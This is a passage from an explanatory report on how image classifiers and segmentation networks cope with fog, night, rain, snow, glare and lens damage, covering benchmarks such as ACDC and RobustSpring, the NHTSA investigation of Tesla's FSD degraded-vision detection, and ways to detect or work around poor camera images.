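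The task is again segmentation, with 19 classes such as road or person. The score for a class is the area that both the network and the correct labelling assign to it, divided by the area that at least one of them assigns to it. The table shows the average score over all classes for two networks, trained either on Cityscapes, a standard set of street scenes in clear weather, or on ACDC.

| Network | Training pictures | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
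|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | Clear weather | 46.4% | 29.0% | 52.6% | 43.3% |
| HRNet | Clear weather | 38.4% | 20.6% | 44.8% | 35.1% |
| RefineNet | ACDC | 65.7% | 55.5% | 68.7% | 65.9% |
| HRNet | ACDC | 74.7% | 65.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% |

HRNet had scored 80.4% on clear-weather street scenes, so it lost more than half of its score in every condition except rain, where it lost a little under half. Some of this loss comes from a different camera and unfamiliar roads. HRNet regained most of the loss after training on ACDC, so the pictures still contained most of the information it needed. It also went from being the weaker network in bad weather, when trained only on clear pictures, to being the stronger one after training on bad weather.

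Training on synthetic fog was a poor substitute for training on real fog. A network trained on the foggy street scenes that Sakaridis's group simulated in 2017 scored 45.6% in real fog, no better than the 46.4% RefineNet scored without any fog in training. A later method that also trained on real foggy photographs reached 51.2%. The comparison is rough, because the methods may differ in more than their training pictures.

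Training on one kind of real weather seemed to help with other kinds. A third network, DeepLabv3+, scored 65.2% in fog after training only on rain, compared with 45.7% after training only on clear pictures. However, the network also learned from ACDC's rainy pictures what Swiss roads look like through that camera, so the rain itself may explain only part of the improvement.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues compared these real conditions with ImageNet-C's corruptions. They trained many segmentation networks on clear street scenes, then tested them on ACDC and on clear scenes with the corruptions added at the middle severity level.

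| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| All fifteen, averaged | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones when comparing networks. They correlated the scores themselves, whereas Taori and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.24, first subtracted what each network's score on clear pictures would predict. Part of the agreement in the first row may therefore only reflect general accuracy. The 0.759 can help someone choose between networks, but it doesn't show that a method for improving the synthetic score will help in real weather, or how large the loss will be.

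In the individual rows, the networks ranked similarly on synthetic and real snow, although the two look quite different. Synthetic fog was a poor predictor of the results in real fog, perhaps because it doesn't vary with distance, and synthetic frost predicted them better. The low figure for night is to be expected because the brightness corruption only makes pictures lighter.

*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) simulates more of the physics of weather. It adds 20 corruptions to a computer-generated video filmed by two virtual cameras. Raindrops and snowflakes follow paths through the three-dimensional scene, so both cameras see the same flake from slightly different angles, and fog thickens with distance. The networks tested estimate how each point moves between frames or how far away it is, and the benchmark measures robustness by how much a corruption changes that estimate.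 For SEA-RAFT, a network with one of the best average scores, the estimated motion changed by 0.2 pixels on average under altered brightness, 1.2 in fog, 8.5 in snow and 16.7 in rain.

Oei and colleagues report that RobustSpring scores indicate real-world robustness in their experiments. This supports using simulated weather as a test, but the result may not apply to ImageNet-C, whose fog and snow lack this physics. It also may not apply to classification, because a falling snowflake's own movement directly disturbs an estimate of motion, while a classifier may be able to ignore the snowflake.

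### Scratches, dirt and ice on the lens

A scratch on a road sign stays sharp in a photograph. A scratch on the lens is much too close to be in focus, so it spreads into a faint smear. Suppose it is 0.1 mm wide and crosses the middle of a round lens opening 2 mm across. It covers

(0.1 × 2) / (π × 1²) ≈ 6%

of the opening, and so blocks about 6% of the light from each point in the scene without hiding any of them. It does more harm when the sun shines on it, because it then scatters light across the picture. The thin, sharp curves that Giulivi and colleagues searched over therefore resemble a scratched sign much more than a scratched lens.

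*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) tested simulated camera faults on object detectors, which find and label each object in a street scene. Most of the detectors performed well despite most scratches and dirt, while flare reduced their precision by varying amounts. Two detectors performed worse with ice than with condensation, most likely because condensation is more transparent. Ice may therefore be a greater concern for operators than scratches, although these results depend on how well the simulated faults match real ones.

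*Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras* (2024) simulated how cracks spread through thin glass under stress and laid the resulting patterns over street photographs. The patterns caused detection errors in YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. The simulated cracks have a realistic shape, but the images match those from a broken lens only if they also reproduce how the glass blurs and bends light.

*Dirty Pixels* (2017) measured the blur and noise of a real phone camera, then applied them to ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. At the lowest light level, with the blur found at the edge of the camera's view, the classifier Inception-v4 was almost 60% less accurate than on the original pictures. Inception-v4 is old, so the size of this loss is weak evidence about current classifiers. The method is still useful because operators can measure the blur and noise of their own camera instead of guessing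 a range.

*Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, describes a collection of real videos from public safety vehicles that includes iced glass, dirty windscreens and moving wipers. But such footage has no clean version of the same moment for comparison. Measuring the loss from a damaged lens directly would require photographing the same scenes through a clean lens and a damaged one, much as the ImageNet-ES experiments repeated scenes under different lighting.

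### The US investigation of Tesla

Evidence from cameras in everyday use is harder to interpret. One of the best-documented cases is Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers and brakes using only cameras, and the driver must watch the road throughout. Because FSD is a whole driving system rather than just an image classifier, a crash can result from its choice of path, its braking or the driver's inattention as well as from a bad image.

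The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which, according to Transport Topics, could provide the basis for seeking a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and planned to examine six more recent incidents. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles, the number equipped with the system, whether or not it failed.

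The alleged defect is in FSD's "degradation detection", the software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. Tesla introduced it in 2021, when it began phasing out radar. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

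Tesla told the agency that it had been developing an update to this software since June 2024. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. According to NHTSA, Tesla has also said publicly that a method called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of vision from glare. Tesla states on its website that FSD needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. But NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, quotes a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asks Tesla in the letter whether these claims are accurate.

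It also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", and asks why a 2024 update changed the degraded-vision alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's answers were due on August 12. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after another Tesla crash in October 2026, lists no outcome for the investigation. As of early December, no defect finding had been reported.

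The nine crashes aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because NHTSA's documents don't include how far FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust. The agency also believes limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. The crashes do show that glare and dust, which ImageNet-C leaves out, matter on real roads.

### Detecting a bad picture

A classifier doesn't have to work in every kind of weather if something reliably detects when it can't. *KS(conf)* (2018) presents a simple test for this. It records how confident the classifier usually is, then compares that with its confidence on a recent batch of pictures. If F₀(t) is the usual share of pictures with confidence below t, and F(t) is the share in the new batch, the test computes the largest gap,

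D = max over t of |F(t) − F₀(t)|.

Suppose 20% of pictures usually have a confidence below 0.6, but in the last 100 pictures the share is 45%. Then the gap D is at least 0.25. For 100 independent pictures, chance would produce a gap above about 0.14 only one time in twenty, so the test raises an alarm. The test needs no labels, and the paper applied it to blurred, rotated, over-exposed and under-exposed pictures, and to broken sensor pixels. A batch test suits a fixed camera whose lens slowly gets dirty, but is much less suitable for a car that drives into a cloud of dust.

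In the ImageNet-ES experiments, Baek and colleagues tested five methods that score how unfamiliar a picture is. The oldest, the classifier's top label probability, tracked its accuracy fairly well from one camera setting to the next. ViM, a newer method that is better at spotting unknown kinds of object, often rated photographs as familiar even when the classifier got almost all of them wrong. These results are averages over 1,000 photographs per setting, but confidence is a much weaker guide within a single picture. ACDC has a score that rewards a network for flagging areas that a person could not recognise from the picture alone. On that score, DeepLabv3+ got 70.0% when it flagged nothing, 67.8% when it used its own confidence and 73.3% with perfect flags.

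Any such detector must also avoid false alarms. Suppose glare or dust blinds a camera for one minute in every thousand, and a detector catches 90% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of the clear ones. Over 100,000 minutes, it gives 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. A driver who gets about eleven false alarms for every real one will probably start to ignore them. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the real cases. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla about this trade-off, including any changes Tesla made to reduce false detections of poor visibility.

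### Better exposure, other sensors and limits on use

Changing the camera's settings can sometimes improve a classifier's accuracy. Lens, a system built by Baek, Han and colleagues, photographs a scene at several settings and keeps the picture on which the classifier is most confident. On the printed pictures, this raised average accuracy from 34.2% with automatic exposure to 59.8%, without changing the classifiers. Trying all 27 settings took 2.41 seconds, which is too long for a moving car. Using only the 18 fastest took 0.16 seconds and still improved one small network from 19.9% to 31.4%. However, no exposure setting can remove fog, and the classifier may be most confident on a picture it gets wrong.

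Radar can help where the camera fails. Car radar uses radio waves about four millimetres long, much longer than a fog droplet is wide, so fog, dust and glare hardly affect it. It can measure the distance and speed of a vehicle ahead, which is the information FSD lacked in some of the crashes. Radar can therefore back up a camera in avoiding collisions, but it can't replace an image classifier because it can't read a speed limit sign or tell a red light from a green one.

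The third option is to use the classifier only in conditions where it is known to work. A certificate could help here even if it covers only mild haze. For example, the brightness and contrast certificates in *TSS* cover white haze at a single distance down to a transmission of about 0.72. For a fixed camera that watches a gate 50 metres away, this means a visibility of about 460 metres. The operator could install a visibility meter and send a guard whenever the reading drops below that. The guarantee would still depend on how closely the local fog follows the formula, and apply only to the views that have a certificate.

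A car can't simply stop using its camera, because a driver has to take over. If the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the road and react, a car at 100 km/h travels about 140 metres in that time. The software therefore has to recognise a bank of fog or dust at least 140 metres before the camera images become too poor to use, or the car has to slow down first.
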